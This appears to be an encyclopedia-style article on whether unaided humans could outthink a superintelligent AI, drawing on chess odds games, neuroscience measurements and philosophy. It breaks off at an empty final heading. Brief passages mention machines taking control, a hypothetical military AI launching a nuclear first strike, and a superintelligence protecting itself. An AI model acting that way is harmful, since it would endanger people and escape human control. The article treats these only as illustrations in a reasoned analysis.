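# Could humans outthink a superintelligent AI without machine help? The size of the gap, the evidence, and how fiction portrays it

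## What would it mean to outthink a superintelligence unaided?

A superintelligence is an artificial intelligence (AI) that outperforms large, well-organised groups of human experts at nearly every intellectual task. Nobody has shown that such a system exists. Writers and scientists have argued for more than a century about how people would fare against a more intelligent machine, and in particular whether they could, unaided, foresee its plans, make better ones and match it in a conflict. Much of the disagreement comes from how they define the terms. Some authors have in mind a machine slightly cleverer than the cleverest person, while others imagine one that no institution on Earth could match. "People" may mean a lone chess player without notes, or the whole scientific profession with its libraries, laboratories and computers.

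### Early history of the question

In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler published a newspaper letter, "Darwin among the Machines", in which he applied the theory of evolution to machinery. He concluded that machines would one day dominate their makers and proposed destroying them all while people still could. Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, referred to Butler in a 1951 lecture, "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory". Turing thought that machines would soon outstrip human powers once they began to think, and that at some stage people would have to expect them to take control, much as Butler had imagined in his novel *Erewhon* (1872).

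Neither man said how much cleverer the machines would be. In 1965 I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", in a passage that Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* reprints. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that people would need to invent nothing further only if the machine were docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control, a condition that later quotations often drop.

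In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge argued in "The Coming Technological Singularity" that once greater-than-human minds arrived, the old models of how the world works would stop applying, so people could no longer rely on them for forecasting. He wrote that he would be surprised if such minds arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

### What counts as a superintelligence

Good compared his machine with the cleverest individual, which is a fairly low bar because people seldom take on their hardest problems alone. In *Superintelligence* (2014), which shaped the modern debate, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms that a superintelligence could take.

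A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. The reading guide *Superintelligence 5* notes that the outside world would seem very slow to it. Scientific American gives the example of a mind that arrives at general relativity within an hour of first thinking about spacetime, whereas Einstein took a decade, or nearly 90,000 times as long.

A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects. To meet the definition in EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*, their joint performance must vastly exceed that of any current cognitive system across many very general domains. Such a system does best on work that can be split into parts, and it improves with more members or better organisation.

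EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence* uses the term for a system that is at least as fast as a typical human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent". It could do intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot do at all, just as a chimpanzee cannot do algebra no matter how much time it has.

How people might compete depends on the form of the superintelligence. They could try to start earlier against an opponent that is only faster, and they could recruit more people against a collective. Neither approach obviously helps against a mind that thinks better.

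Bostrom's scheme has its critics. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* finds three quite different conceptions of intelligence at work in the book and no substantial discussion of what the word means. One way round the difficulty is to leave the inner nature of intelligence alone and compare results. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, take this route. They start from a score that two of the report's contributors, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, proposed in 2007:

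Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent being measured, and the sum runs over every task μ that a computer could in principle simulate. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected reward on that task. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the task, so simpler tasks count for more. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no general procedure exists for finding K. Genewein and colleagues do not use the formula literally, but take from it the idea that intelligence is a continuum on which the human level is one point.

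One working definition measures AI against people. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system at roughly the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks, while artificial superintelligence has superhuman abilities across virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. That excludes AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that plays the board game Go better than any professional, because it does nothing else. A superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology and learning available in 2010. It must also finish sooner, "say by a factor of 10 or more". Even 10,000 people working for ten years would put in 100,000 person-years, the effort of an entire research field or a large corporation.

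Genewein and colleagues include a date in that definition because human ability grows with human tools, so a comparison with "what people can do" has no stable meaning without one. If people were allowed any technology, they could match a superintelligence on every task by building one and asking it. No machine could ever count as superhuman under that rule. Experts limited to the tools of 2010 could not build a superintelligence, even with ten years to work.

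Genewein and colleagues also consider a higher bar, under which a system is superintelligent if working with a large group of people would not improve its results. They set this definition aside, partly because people might keep improving themselves with AI for a long time, and partly because it hides the fact that somebody still has to judge which results are useful.

This demanding definition settles part of the question in advance. If a machine reliably outperforms tens of thousands of coordinated experts on virtually every task, then those experts cannot outthink it on those tasks, and no experiment could show otherwise. The definition leaves open whether anyone can build such a machine, how wide the gap would be, and whether more people or more time would close it. The word "virtually" also allows exceptions, and one of them might decide a conflict.

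Nobody has shown that any current system meets this standard, although several exceed people in particular fields. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof, developed with the company's Claude model, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Proof-checking software has confirmed it, although International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge steered the project and that no person yet fully understands the result. Two days later Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. He named no model and gave no specific evidence, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026), and the AI researcher Yann LeCun objected that fully self-driving cars still do not exist. The proof is a single result in one field, and Understanding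 AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that the ability behind it does not extend far beyond mathematics and coding.

### What counts as unaided

In the strict sense, "unaided" means people using brains, speech, paper and institutions, but no computers. In the loose sense, they may also use ordinary computers and software, but no AI. The experts in the DeepMind definition are close to the loose sense, since in 2010 they would have had search engines, spreadsheets and simulation software. They would also have had chess programs stronger than any grandmaster, which is slightly more help than the loose sense allows. They would hardly think better without computers, so a machine that outperformed them with computers would outperform them without computers by at least as much.

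"Unaided" people can reasonably keep their paper and their institutions, because no human being has ever planned anything without language or company. *machine learning futures 6* (2016), a commentary on Bostrom's book, goes further and argues that individual intelligence evolved because people needed to model one another to plan together. If so, individual and collective intelligence cannot be cleanly separated, and a test of "the human mind" that excludes other humans tests something artificial. The post presents this as its author's belief, not an experimental result, but one can accept that a general staff or a university is a human way of thinking without accepting the evolutionary story.

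If people working unaided may use paper, they could in principle carry out a computer program's steps by hand and so find out exactly what it will do. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* raises this possibility with the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. A person who worked through one position every second, day and night, would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its search, and over a thousand years to reproduce a move on which it spent three minutes.

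Even with unlimited time, working through a chess program by hand would be a strange kind of human victory, because the clerk who fills in the sheets need not understand chess and the strength of the move comes from the program. It seems more sensible to treat hand-copying a machine's calculations as machine help, however slow, and to exclude it from both senses of "unaided".

### Outthinking and winning

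Outthinking an opponent means producing better plans, more accurate predictions or stronger arguments. It often goes together with winning, which means getting the outcome one wants, but winning also depends on resources, position and luck. A poor poker player wins many individual hands against a good one, and an army with the better plan but a tenth of the soldiers will usually lose.

Chess features in this debate because it removes most of these other factors. Both sides start with the same pieces and see the whole board, and chance plays no part, so the result is close to a pure measure of who thought better about the position. Almost nothing outside games works like this. Chess results are therefore good evidence about outthinking, but much weaker evidence about who would win a war, where one side may start with all the factories.

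A superintelligence would face limits that have little to do with how well it thinks. Genewein and colleagues point out that experiments on living organisms or economies run in real time unless someone can simulate them precisely, that building things takes energy and materials, and that measurements have finite precision. They conclude that a superintelligence would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful. They also caution that we can't tell from these limits which particular feats would be beyond it, a point that defenders of human chances tend to leave out.

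People could also outthink an AI and still lose to it. Scientific American notes that an AI need not be especially clever to be a grave threat. In its example, a narrow military system connected to nuclear missiles launches a first strike because more people on its own side would die if it waited. Such a machine could devastate a population that outthinks it at almost everything. Likewise, people might survive a conflict with a superior mind through numbers or geography, but their survival would not show that they had understood its plans.

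### Seeing the defeat but not the moves

Suppose a novice sits down to play Magnus Carlsen, the Norwegian grandmaster and former world champion. The novice knows almost for certain how the game will end. What the novice cannot know is which moves Carlsen will make or how they will bring the end about. This state of mind is called Vingean uncertainty, after Vernor Vinge, who as a young writer had tried to write a story about a superhumanly intelligent person and received a rejection from his editor saying that neither he nor anyone else could write it. (The related rule for fiction, that a character cannot be much smarter than the author, goes by the name of Vinge's Law.)

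Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* argues that anyone who could predict Deep Blue's every move could play chess as well as Deep Blue by making the predicted moves. Deep Blue's programmers could not do this, but they knew it would steer the game towards winning positions, so they could predict the result of its moves better than the moves themselves.

The explainer *What is Vingean uncertainty?* shows why it is hard to plan against a much stronger player. A chess novice might plan to attack on the h-file if the opponent castles kingside, and prepare similar responses to other moves. But the novice can only prepare for moves they have thought of. A much stronger player wins by playing moves the novice did not consider, or by playing expected moves for reasons the novice did not see.

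Arbital makes the point clearer by imagining a second machine. Suppose that on every turn a spectator assigns a probability to each move Deep Blue might make. If there are twenty legal moves and the spectator has no idea which one Deep Blue will choose, each gets 5 per cent. A program called RandomBlue then picks its moves at random with those same probabilities. The spectator's predictions for any single turn are the same for both machines, but the spectator expects Deep Blue to win its game and RandomBlue to play badly.

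Deep Blue plays the move it calculates to have the highest expected value. When that move looks poor to a spectator, the calculation most likely accounted for something the spectator missed, and the spectator should now expect the opponent to lose sooner. The same move from RandomBlue is probably just a bad move drawn at random, which improves the opponent's chances.

This claim is weaker than the common one that people can know nothing about a mind greater than their own. Arbital rejects the stronger claim, using the example of an alien machine whose purpose nobody knows. An engineer who found metal pipes and superconducting cables in it could still recognise efficient ways of moving material and power, and infer that something intelligent had built it. Similarly, people might foresee that a superintelligence would gather energy or protect itself, even if they didn't know what it ultimately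 wanted.

Confidence about the outcome still requires grounds, though. In chess, the rules fix the goal and past games establish who is stronger. Outside chess, an observer may know neither the goal nor who is stronger, and unpredictable behaviour alone does not establish either. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* notes that a machine might keep surprising people by searching among strategies they find hard to think about, even if it is less capable than they are overall.

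The uncertainty is also smaller when the problem is smaller. A novice can predict Carlsen's next move when only one is legal. If a game is simple and closed enough that people already know the best play, greater intelligence gives no further advantage. A child who has learned noughts and crosses properly, for example, can hold any opponent to a draw.

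## How far above the human mind could a machine mind be?

Nobody can measure the gap between people and a machine that does not yet exist, but researchers can compare people with today's computers on specific abilities. They know roughly how fast brain cells signal, how much a person can hold in mind and how quickly people pass on what they know. Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital minds over biological ones. A computer can take in and put out information faster, process it faster and keep more of it in memory. A program can also move to a better machine, run as multiple exact copies and combine what those copies learn.

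All six advantages grow with computing power, while human brains change little. Better chips, higher spending and more efficient algorithms together multiply "effective compute", the amount of useful calculation available, by about ten each year, an estimate Genewein and colleagues consider conservative. Another decade at that rate would multiply it by ten billion. They don't claim the rate will last, and more computing power doesn't necessarily make a mind proportionally better. They note that brute-force search fails on almost every realistic problem, however much computing power it has.

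### Speed

Nerve cells signal by firing brief electrical pulses, or spikes. In *Firing Frequency Maxima of Fast-Spiking Neurons in Human, Monkey, and Mouse Neocortex*, Wang, Ke and colleagues (2016) measured how fast the quickest cells in the human cortex can fire. They took slices of brain tissue that surgeons had removed from 24 patients, most of them with epilepsy, and drove 92 fast-spiking neurons with increasingly strong currents until the spikes faded. Over half a second, the cells reached an average peak of 338 spikes a second. The shortest gaps between spikes corresponded to a rate of 453 a second on average, and 856 in the quickest cell.

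Ordinary firing rates are far lower because each spike uses a lot of energy. Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, estimated how much energy the human cortex gets from glucose and how much each spike uses. The supply supports an average of only 0.16 spikes per second per neuron, or one every six seconds. When he stretched his assumptions to lower the energy per spike, the figure rose only to 0.94. Recordings from living people are broadly consistent with this. *Functional Characterization of Human Pluripotent Stem Cell-Derived Models of the Brain* puts typical cortical rates at 0.1 to 1.4 spikes per second, although some studies report 4 to 7.

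A computer processor's clock ticks about three billion times a second, some 3.5 million times as fast as the quickest of these neurons. A tick and a spike do very different amounts of work, so this ratio doesn't show how much faster a machine could think, though people sometimes quote it as if it did. By Lennie's figures, the cortex has about 19 billion neurons, and each spike reaches some 17,500 connections to other cells. Even at the low average rate, around 50 trillion signals arrive every second. Nobody knows how many steps of arithmetic would do the same job. If a program needed 3.5 million ticks to do what a brain does between two spikes of its quickest cell, it would think no faster than a person.

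Suppose the machine's speed advantage were far smaller, at 1,000 times. It could do a year of uninterrupted human thought in under nine hours, and 19 years' worth in a week. If a person paused for two seconds before answering a question, the pause would be equivalent to about half an hour for the machine.

Such a mind would have to wait 82 years of its own time for the result of a month-long experiment on mice. In *The AI Cargo Cult*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) calls the belief that only a shortage of intelligence holds progress back "thinkism". He argues that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. This goes a little too far, since better thinking can also find more in old data. Astronomers had known for more than fifty years that Mercury's orbit drifts slightly from its predicted path when Einstein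 explained the drift with general relativity. Still, a mind that thinks a thousand times faster than ours might have only a small advantage on any job that consists mostly of experiments.

### Bandwidth and working memory

People are also slow at turning thought into action. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, collected measurements from most of a century and put the usual rate at about 10 bits a second. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. They counted only the differences in a person's actions that matter to the task. For example, an advanced typist types 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist works at about 10 bits a second.

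Other activities give similar results. A champion who solves a Rubik's cube blindfolded first studies it for about 5.5 seconds. Identifying which of roughly 2^65 arrangements it shows in that time requires taking in 11.8 bits a second. Memorising a shuffled pack of cards at record speed requires about 18 bits a second, and playing the computer game StarCraft professionally about 10. Reading and recognising objects have the highest rates, at 28 to 50. The senses deliver about a billion bits a second, a hundred million times as much as people act on.

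The neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski object that the 10-bit figure covers only deliberate thought. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026) reports their view that unconscious control of the body occupies most of the brain and spinal cord. Sauerbrei nevertheless called the 10-bit finding "airtight" for conscious tasks, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025). Planning and argument are conscious tasks, so the objection makes little difference here.

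More importantly, the rate measures only the results of thinking, not the effort behind them. A chess player who spends ten minutes choosing among thirty legal moves produces fewer than five bits, however deep the calculation, so a low rate doesn't mean that human thought is shallow. It is evidence that people are slow to read, write, give orders and check work, whereas current language models can take in several books in seconds. A machine could produce plans much faster than anyone could read them.

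Being slow may even have some benefit. Genewein and colleagues report the computer scientist Neil Lawrence's argument that people form deep models of the world and of one another because they can communicate so little. Someone who can pass on only a few bits has to work out which ones matter. A machine without this limit might never learn to form useful abstractions, or might form very different ones. Models trained on human writing do seem to pick up human abstractions, but Genewein and colleagues leave open whether that is enough.

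Working memory, which holds what a person is thinking about at the moment, is also small. *Expanded taxonomies of human memory* traces the usual estimate from George Miller's seven items, give or take two, to Nelson Cowan's later figure of about four. These items are "chunks", or meaningful groups. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* gives the example 911 007 101 123, which is twelve digits but only four chunks. The number also varies with the material. People can recall around eight digits or six words, but only one or two shaded cubes. Psychologists haven't settled on a number, and in *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024) ran five experiments to compare a four-unit model with a seven-unit one.

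Whether human working memory holds four chunks or seven hardly matters for this comparison, because a computer can keep millions of items available at once. Paper makes up for part of the difference. An engineer can write down ten thousand facts about a bridge and work on it one joint at a time. Paper helps less when each part of a problem affects all the others, because the engineer can still hold only a few chunks of the notes in mind at a time and may never think of the two facts that matter at the same moment.

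### Copying and shared learning

Every new surgeon needs well over a decade of training, but a digital expert needs training only once. Its owner can then copy the program with everything it has learned, run a thousand copies for an afternoon and switch them off. A backup could also restore a copy that an enemy had destroyed.

Copies of an AI system can learn from one another in ways that people cannot. Training makes many small adjustments to the numbers inside the system, and identical copies can average their adjustments so that each learns from what the others encountered. People have to put what they know into words. Zheng and Meister give 160 words a minute as a comfortable speed for listeners. At that rate, a 100,000-word book takes more than ten hours to read aloud, and the listener will forget most of it.

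Sharing between machines also has limits. Genewein and colleagues point out that a recording of somebody else's decisions may not be enough to learn how to decide, because it doesn't show what a different choice would have led to. Exact copies also have the same faults, so a thousand of them may have little more knowledge than one.

### The chimpanzee and Einstein

A machine could have all these advantages and still think the same kinds of thoughts as a person. People who argue that a mind could be better in kind usually compare humans with chimpanzees. A chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human one and has much the same structure, and the two species share an ancestor that lived only six or seven million years ago. Yet no chimpanzee has proved a theorem or planned a harvest. A chimpanzee that thought a thousand times faster would presumably just have more thoughts of the same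 kind. If such a modest change in the brain had such large effects, another change might have equally large ones.

But humans with brains much like ours also lived for around 200,000 years before anyone did algebra. Unlike chimpanzees, they had language good enough to build up knowledge over generations. Perhaps a species can make that kind of leap only once. Or there may be further thresholds that people cannot imagine, just as a chimpanzee cannot imagine algebra. With only one example, we can't tell which is right.

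Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI, extended the comparison to differences between people in his essay "My Childhood Role Model" (2008). He wrote that the village idiot and Einstein are almost at the same point on a scale of intelligence that includes mice and chimpanzees, although most people picture them at opposite ends. Part of his argument was that sexual reproduction shuffles genes in every generation, so a complicated organ can evolve only if nearly everyone in the species carries the genes for it. Einstein and the village idiot must therefore have brains of the same basic design, with small differences in how well they work. Yudkowsky concluded that an AI could go from below the least intelligent person to above the most intelligent in a short time, and that nothing suggests the scale ends just past Einstein.

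The history of chess gives his first conclusion little support. In 1967 the program Mac Hack was already playing amateurs in tournaments, but another thirty years passed before a machine beat a reigning world champion in a match. As for his second conclusion, the small gap between two people doesn't show how much room there is above them both.

The brain's limited energy supply gives some reason to think a machine mind could surpass ours. By Lennie's figures, raising the cortex's average firing rate to 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain now uses, and raising it to 13 would take more than the whole body uses. The brain's energy budget lets only about one cortical neuron in 312 send a strong signal at any moment. The brain evolved in an animal that had to find its own food, and it would be a strange coincidence if the best brain such an animal could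 feed were also the best that physics allows. More firing need not mean better thinking, but a machine with its own power station would be free of this limit.

Language models train mostly on human writing, but this may not limit them to a human level, because predicting what a person writes can require knowing more than the writer. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, from the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes this argument with a thought experiment about Tycho Brahe, the sixteenth-century astronomer who recorded the positions of the planets without finding the laws behind them. An AI that had to predict the next entry in Brahe's journal would do better if it worked out how Mars moves, even though Brahe never did.

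This shows that training on human data does not, in principle, limit a model to human ability. Current training methods may not get past the human level in practice, and the website acknowledges in a note that language models trained on orbits have failed to apply Newton's mechanics. Its working example is AlphaGo, which learned from human games and went on to beat the best human players.

### Can people understand anything that can be understood?

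David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist who helped found the theory of quantum computing, thinks no mind could differ from ours in kind. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he described people as "universal explainers", able to understand anything that can be understood, given enough time and memory.

Deutsch's argument, often called the universality thesis, begins with computers. Any general-purpose computer can run every program that another can, though perhaps more slowly and with extra storage. A person with pencil and paper can also follow any program, so in principle people could do any calculation a superintelligence could. People explain things by making guesses and criticising them, and Deutsch sees no limit to what they can explain this way. He thinks calling some part of nature forever inexplicable is no better than calling it supernatural. In his account, chimpanzees are below the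 universality threshold, people are above it, and there is no higher threshold. Minds above the universality threshold differ only in speed and memory, and people can extend both with tools.

Even if all of this is right, people might still understand a machine's ideas too slowly to compete with it. Kelly argues, against people who expect computers to reproduce human thought, that all computation is equivalent only with unlimited time and memory, and no real machine has either. This is also a reason not to use Deutsch's thesis to predict who would win a contest. People who needed three hundred years to understand an opponent's plan would lose before they understood it. Most of the tools that could close the gap in speed are computers, which people who are unaided in the strict sense can't use.

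The thesis also barely addresses discovery. Many students can follow a proof they would never have found, and a rival who always finds the idea first will win even if everyone else can understand it afterwards.

The philosopher Colin McGinn holds nearly the opposite view. In "Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?" (1989), he argued that each kind of mind can form only certain concepts and so cannot understand some truths, a limit he called "cognitive closure". Rats will never grasp particle physics, and McGinn saw no reason to think humans are the one animal without such limits. His main example was consciousness. People know their own experience through introspection and the brain through the senses, and neither gives them access to both. He thought that some natural property of the brain links it to experience, but that humans cannot form a concept of that property.

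Deutsch and McGinn disagree about whether some truths are beyond human understanding, as many are for other animals. The limits of every other species support McGinn, but past claims that something was unknowable have a poor record. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte declared that nobody would ever learn what the stars are made of, and within about thirty years astronomers were working out their chemistry from starlight. McGinn's thesis is also hard to test, because anyone who could explain a truth supposedly beyond human understanding would show that it wasn't. If he is right, a machine might know things that people could never grasp, however long they had. That would affect a conflict only if the knowledge were useful, and an explanation of consciousness might not be.

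### Is intelligence one scale?

The chimpanzee and Einstein arguments both assume that minds can be ranked on a single scale. Kelly denies that such a scale exists. No zoologist could rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by general intelligence, he writes, and a squirrel remembers the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person could do. He sees intelligence as a mix of many abilities with trade-offs between them, so a mind built to do everything will lose to specialists at each task. He compares minds to machines, which as a class beat people at running, lifting and cutting, though no single machine beats an average person at everything.

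This is a good argument against drawing the line, but a weaker one against the idea of a superintelligence, because one thing can beat another on every count without any common scale. A runner who is faster than you at every distance is the better runner, and we can say so without deciding how many sprints equal a marathon. The trade-offs needn't matter much either, because a data centre can hold a thousand specialist programs and send each problem to the right one. Genewein and colleagues expressly allow a superintelligence to be such a collective. Kelly's prediction that no single entity will outdo people at everything they do is therefore a forecast about engineering that could prove right or wrong.

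The Legg-Hutter measure, whose formula appeared earlier, produces a single number by taking a weighted average of performance over tasks. A task's weight halves with every extra bit in K, the length of the shortest program that describes the task, so ten more bits cut the weight to about a thousandth. K depends partly on which programming language the measurer chooses, so the ranking depends on a convention, as Kelly would expect. Most of the tasks would also interest no one.

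The scale still has a top, which is Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI. AIXI considers every computable world it might be in, gives more weight to simpler ones, updates the weights as evidence comes in, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Another agent may beat it at a particular task, but none can have a higher weighted average reward across all these worlds. No computer can run AIXI, and programs that approximate it by brute force need rapidly growing amounts of computing power for each small improvement. Nobody can calculate where people fall on this scale, so we can't use it to work out how much of the scale lies above them.

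Kelly suspects that a machine mind might not be far above the human mind. He argues that every physical quantity seems to be finite, so intelligence probably is too, and he asks what evidence there is that humans aren't already at the limit. The brain's energy budget is some evidence that we aren't. Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off near the human level, at least for large groups of AI systems, because these could keep using more computing power.

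François Chollet, a French AI researcher, argues for a narrow gap on different grounds. In "The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion" (2017), he argued that intelligence works only as part of a body, an environment and a culture. A human brain in an octopus's body, in his example, might well die within days. He also argued that people with exceptional test scores seldom have exceptional achievements, because their circumstances limit them, and that most of what makes a modern person capable is outside the brain, in language, books and institutions. He concluded that a much better brain would soon be limited by its surroundings.

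Yudkowsky replied the same year that human brains evolved on the savannah and then put people on the Moon, although nothing in their ancestors' surroundings had prepared them for it. A mind can evidently succeed at tasks far outside the setting it came from. An AI would also start with human culture, since it could read what people have written. Chollet's point applies more strongly to acting on ideas than to having them. A machine with superb ideas would still need laboratories, money and people willing to carry out its instructions, and other people would partly control how quickly it got them.

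### Limits on any mind

Genewein and colleagues also list limits that no intelligence could overcome, starting with physical ones. No signal travels faster than light. A region of finite size and energy can hold only so much information, and matter can compute only so fast. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit, about 3 × 10^(−21) joules at body temperature. These limits are very distant. A brain runs on about 20 watts, enough for nearly 7 × 10^21 erasures a second at that minimum, which is over a hundred million times the number of signals that reach synapses in the cortex each second.

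In the speculative paper *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics*, Li (2026) tries to derive a ceiling on human understanding from Landauer's principle. Li argues that an agent can grasp a change in the world as a single step only if the shortest description of that change fits within the agent's energy budget. Beyond this limit, which Li calls the "Intelligence Horizon", people could check that a superintelligence's plan had worked but could never understand why. Li's example is AlphaGo's move 37 in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which experts first took for a mistake.

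The energy figures don't support this. The thermodynamic limit is far above anything that happens in a brain, so it can't be what made the move hard to follow. A person can also break any computation into steps as small as they like. Completing all the steps may take longer than a lifetime, but Deutsch already allows for limits on time and memory.

Some of the other limits, such as the time that experiments and construction take, would narrow the gap on particular tasks. So would missing information and chance, since no amount of thought can supply a measurement that nobody has made, and the best mind can't predict a fair coin toss better than a child can. How often missing information and chance decide the outcome in war and politics depends more on those subjects than on intelligence.

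Complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. For many planning problems, nobody knows a method that always finds the best answer quickly. A salesman looking for the shortest round trip through 20 cities has about 6 × 10^16 possible routes, and each added city multiplies that number. A superintelligence would probably face the same growth. But these results mostly concern worst cases and exact answers, and good approximate methods already find nearly perfect routes through thousands of cities. A superintelligence could therefore plan far better than any person without ever solving the hardest cases exactly.

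Logic also imposes limits. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of rules for arithmetic that a machine could list leaves some true statements without a proof. Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. The physicist Roger Penrose has suggested that people escape such limits because consciousness may depend on physics that no computer could simulate. Genewein and colleagues mention his idea as a dissent from the widely accepted assumption that a computer can simulate any physical process.

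Unless Penrose is right, every limit on the list also applies to people. A machine slightly better than the best human institutions would be consistent with all of them, as would one a million times better.

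## How large a head start do people need against a stronger player?

A weaker player can still beat a stronger one by starting far enough ahead, however wide the gap between them. Chess players have long used head starts to make uneven games worth playing. In a game at "odds", the stronger player begins with a piece missing, and the pair can adjust the handicap until they win equally often. That handicap measures how much material makes up for the difference in skill. In *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, the American grandmaster Larry Kaufman reported that five programs he runs on his home computers had played more than a million odds games against people by December 2025.

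### What a rating gap means

Chess players measure skill with Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. If the opponent's rating is d points higher, a player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. With a gap of 400 points, the expected score is 1/(1 + 10), or about 9 per cent. With a gap of 800 it is 1/(1 + 100), just under 1 per cent. Beyond that, each further 400 points divides the score by about ten.

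*Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* puts the chess engine Stockfish's rating at about 3700 and the highest human rating, Magnus Carlsen's, at 2882. With a gap of 818 points, Carlsen at his peak could expect to score about one point in a hundred games, probably from two draws. This is an extrapolation, because engines get their ratings mostly by playing other engines.

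The formula also works backwards. Someone who scores a fraction S against opponents with an average rating of R has performed like a player rated

R + 400 · log₁₀(S / (1 − S))

This "performance rating" can measure how strong an engine is without a rook, as if it were a separate player.

### Thirty-one games without a rook

Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is a free chess program that learned by playing against itself, and volunteers have built special versions of it for odds games. On 29 November 2025, nineteen people played these versions at a chess club in Jerusalem. Each had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, and could win prize money for wins and draws. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*, the players generally used real boards and entered their moves online only when ready. Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to twelve games at once on a home computer.

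In 31 of the 38 games, Leela started without a rook. A master who lost a rook for nothing in an ordinary game would normally resign. Leela won 18 of the 31 games, drew 8 and lost 5, for a score of 22 points, or 71 per cent. Against opponents with an average rating of 2166, that score gives a performance rating of 2321, slightly above the 2300 rating at which the international chess federation, FIDE, awards its FIDE Master title.

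This figure may be too low. Twelve of the 17 people who played at rook odds were aged 12 to 23, and young players are often stronger than their ratings. Leela also did better against stronger opponents. In 17 games against titled players it won 9, drew 5 and lost 3, a performance rating of 2417. The project attributes this to early draws by repetition, which weaker players accept and stronger ones decline. Leela often allows these draws when the opening has gone badly, because it plays as if its opponent were good enough to score 50 per cent at the odds.

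Even with a large head start, players had to play carefully to win. Lichess, the website that hosted the games, grades accuracy out of 100 by checking each move with Stockfish. Nobody won with an accuracy below 97 per cent. Some players lost with 90 to 92 per cent, and others drew with as much as 94. The grade depends on how much each move reduces a player's winning chances, so small mistakes barely lower it while the player is far ahead. The winners' grades were therefore high partly because they kept their lead.

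All five human winners simplified the game into an endgame they could win. Leela won its games through long tactical complications, the kind masters can usually work out with enough time. Typically, its opponent's lead shrank gradually until one serious mistake made the game close, and the opponent then lost after a few smaller mistakes.

The other seven games had different handicaps. Leela won both games in which it gave up one knight, including one against the highest-rated player present. Playing without either knight against weaker opponents, it won one game, drew three and lost one. From all the games, the project estimated that with long time limits, Leela without a rook would be an even match for a player rated about 2400, and Leela without a knight would be an even match for a strong grandmaster rated about 2600.

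Leela's rating in ordinary chess is above 3600, so playing without a knight lowers its rating by roughly 1,000 points, while giving up a rook instead lowers it by only about 200 more. One possible reason is that once the human has a winning position on paper, the result depends on how often the human makes mistakes, and a larger lead makes mistakes only gradually less likely. An earlier rule of thumb, from Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge*, was about 70 rating points for each point of material, with a knight counting as 3 points and a rook as 4.6. By that rule, the step from knight to rook would be worth about 110 rating points rather than 200, so these exchange rates are rough.

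### What thinking time is worth

The same program had already played many blitz games without a rook, most with three minutes for each player plus two seconds a move. Against grandmasters from the world's top 50, with an average rating of 2714, it won 39, drew 11 and lost 9. That is a performance rating of 2909, which is 588 points higher than in Jerusalem. Leela moved quickly in both settings, so most of the difference must come from the people, who played much better when they had time to think.

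In a 60-move game, the blitz players had about five minutes each and the Jerusalem players about two hours, or 24 times as long. If the whole difference came from thinking time, each doubling would be worth nearly 130 points. But the blitz opponents were also far stronger, and Leela tends to perform better against stronger opponents. If we count only the titled players in Jerusalem, the difference falls to 492 points, close to the usual estimate of 500 for the gap between human blitz and classical play.

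Extra time can therefore substitute for extra material. After the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura lost a blitz match to Leela at knight odds, Kaufman's *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* suggested two ways to make it even. Nakamura could have ten minutes plus five seconds a move, about three times as long, or he could keep the blitz limit and receive rook odds. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* reported that Nakamura later played at rook odds and lost by 9.5 to 4.5. He had lost by 14 to 2 at knight odds, so the bigger handicap helped him, though less than he had expected.

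### A queen for a knight

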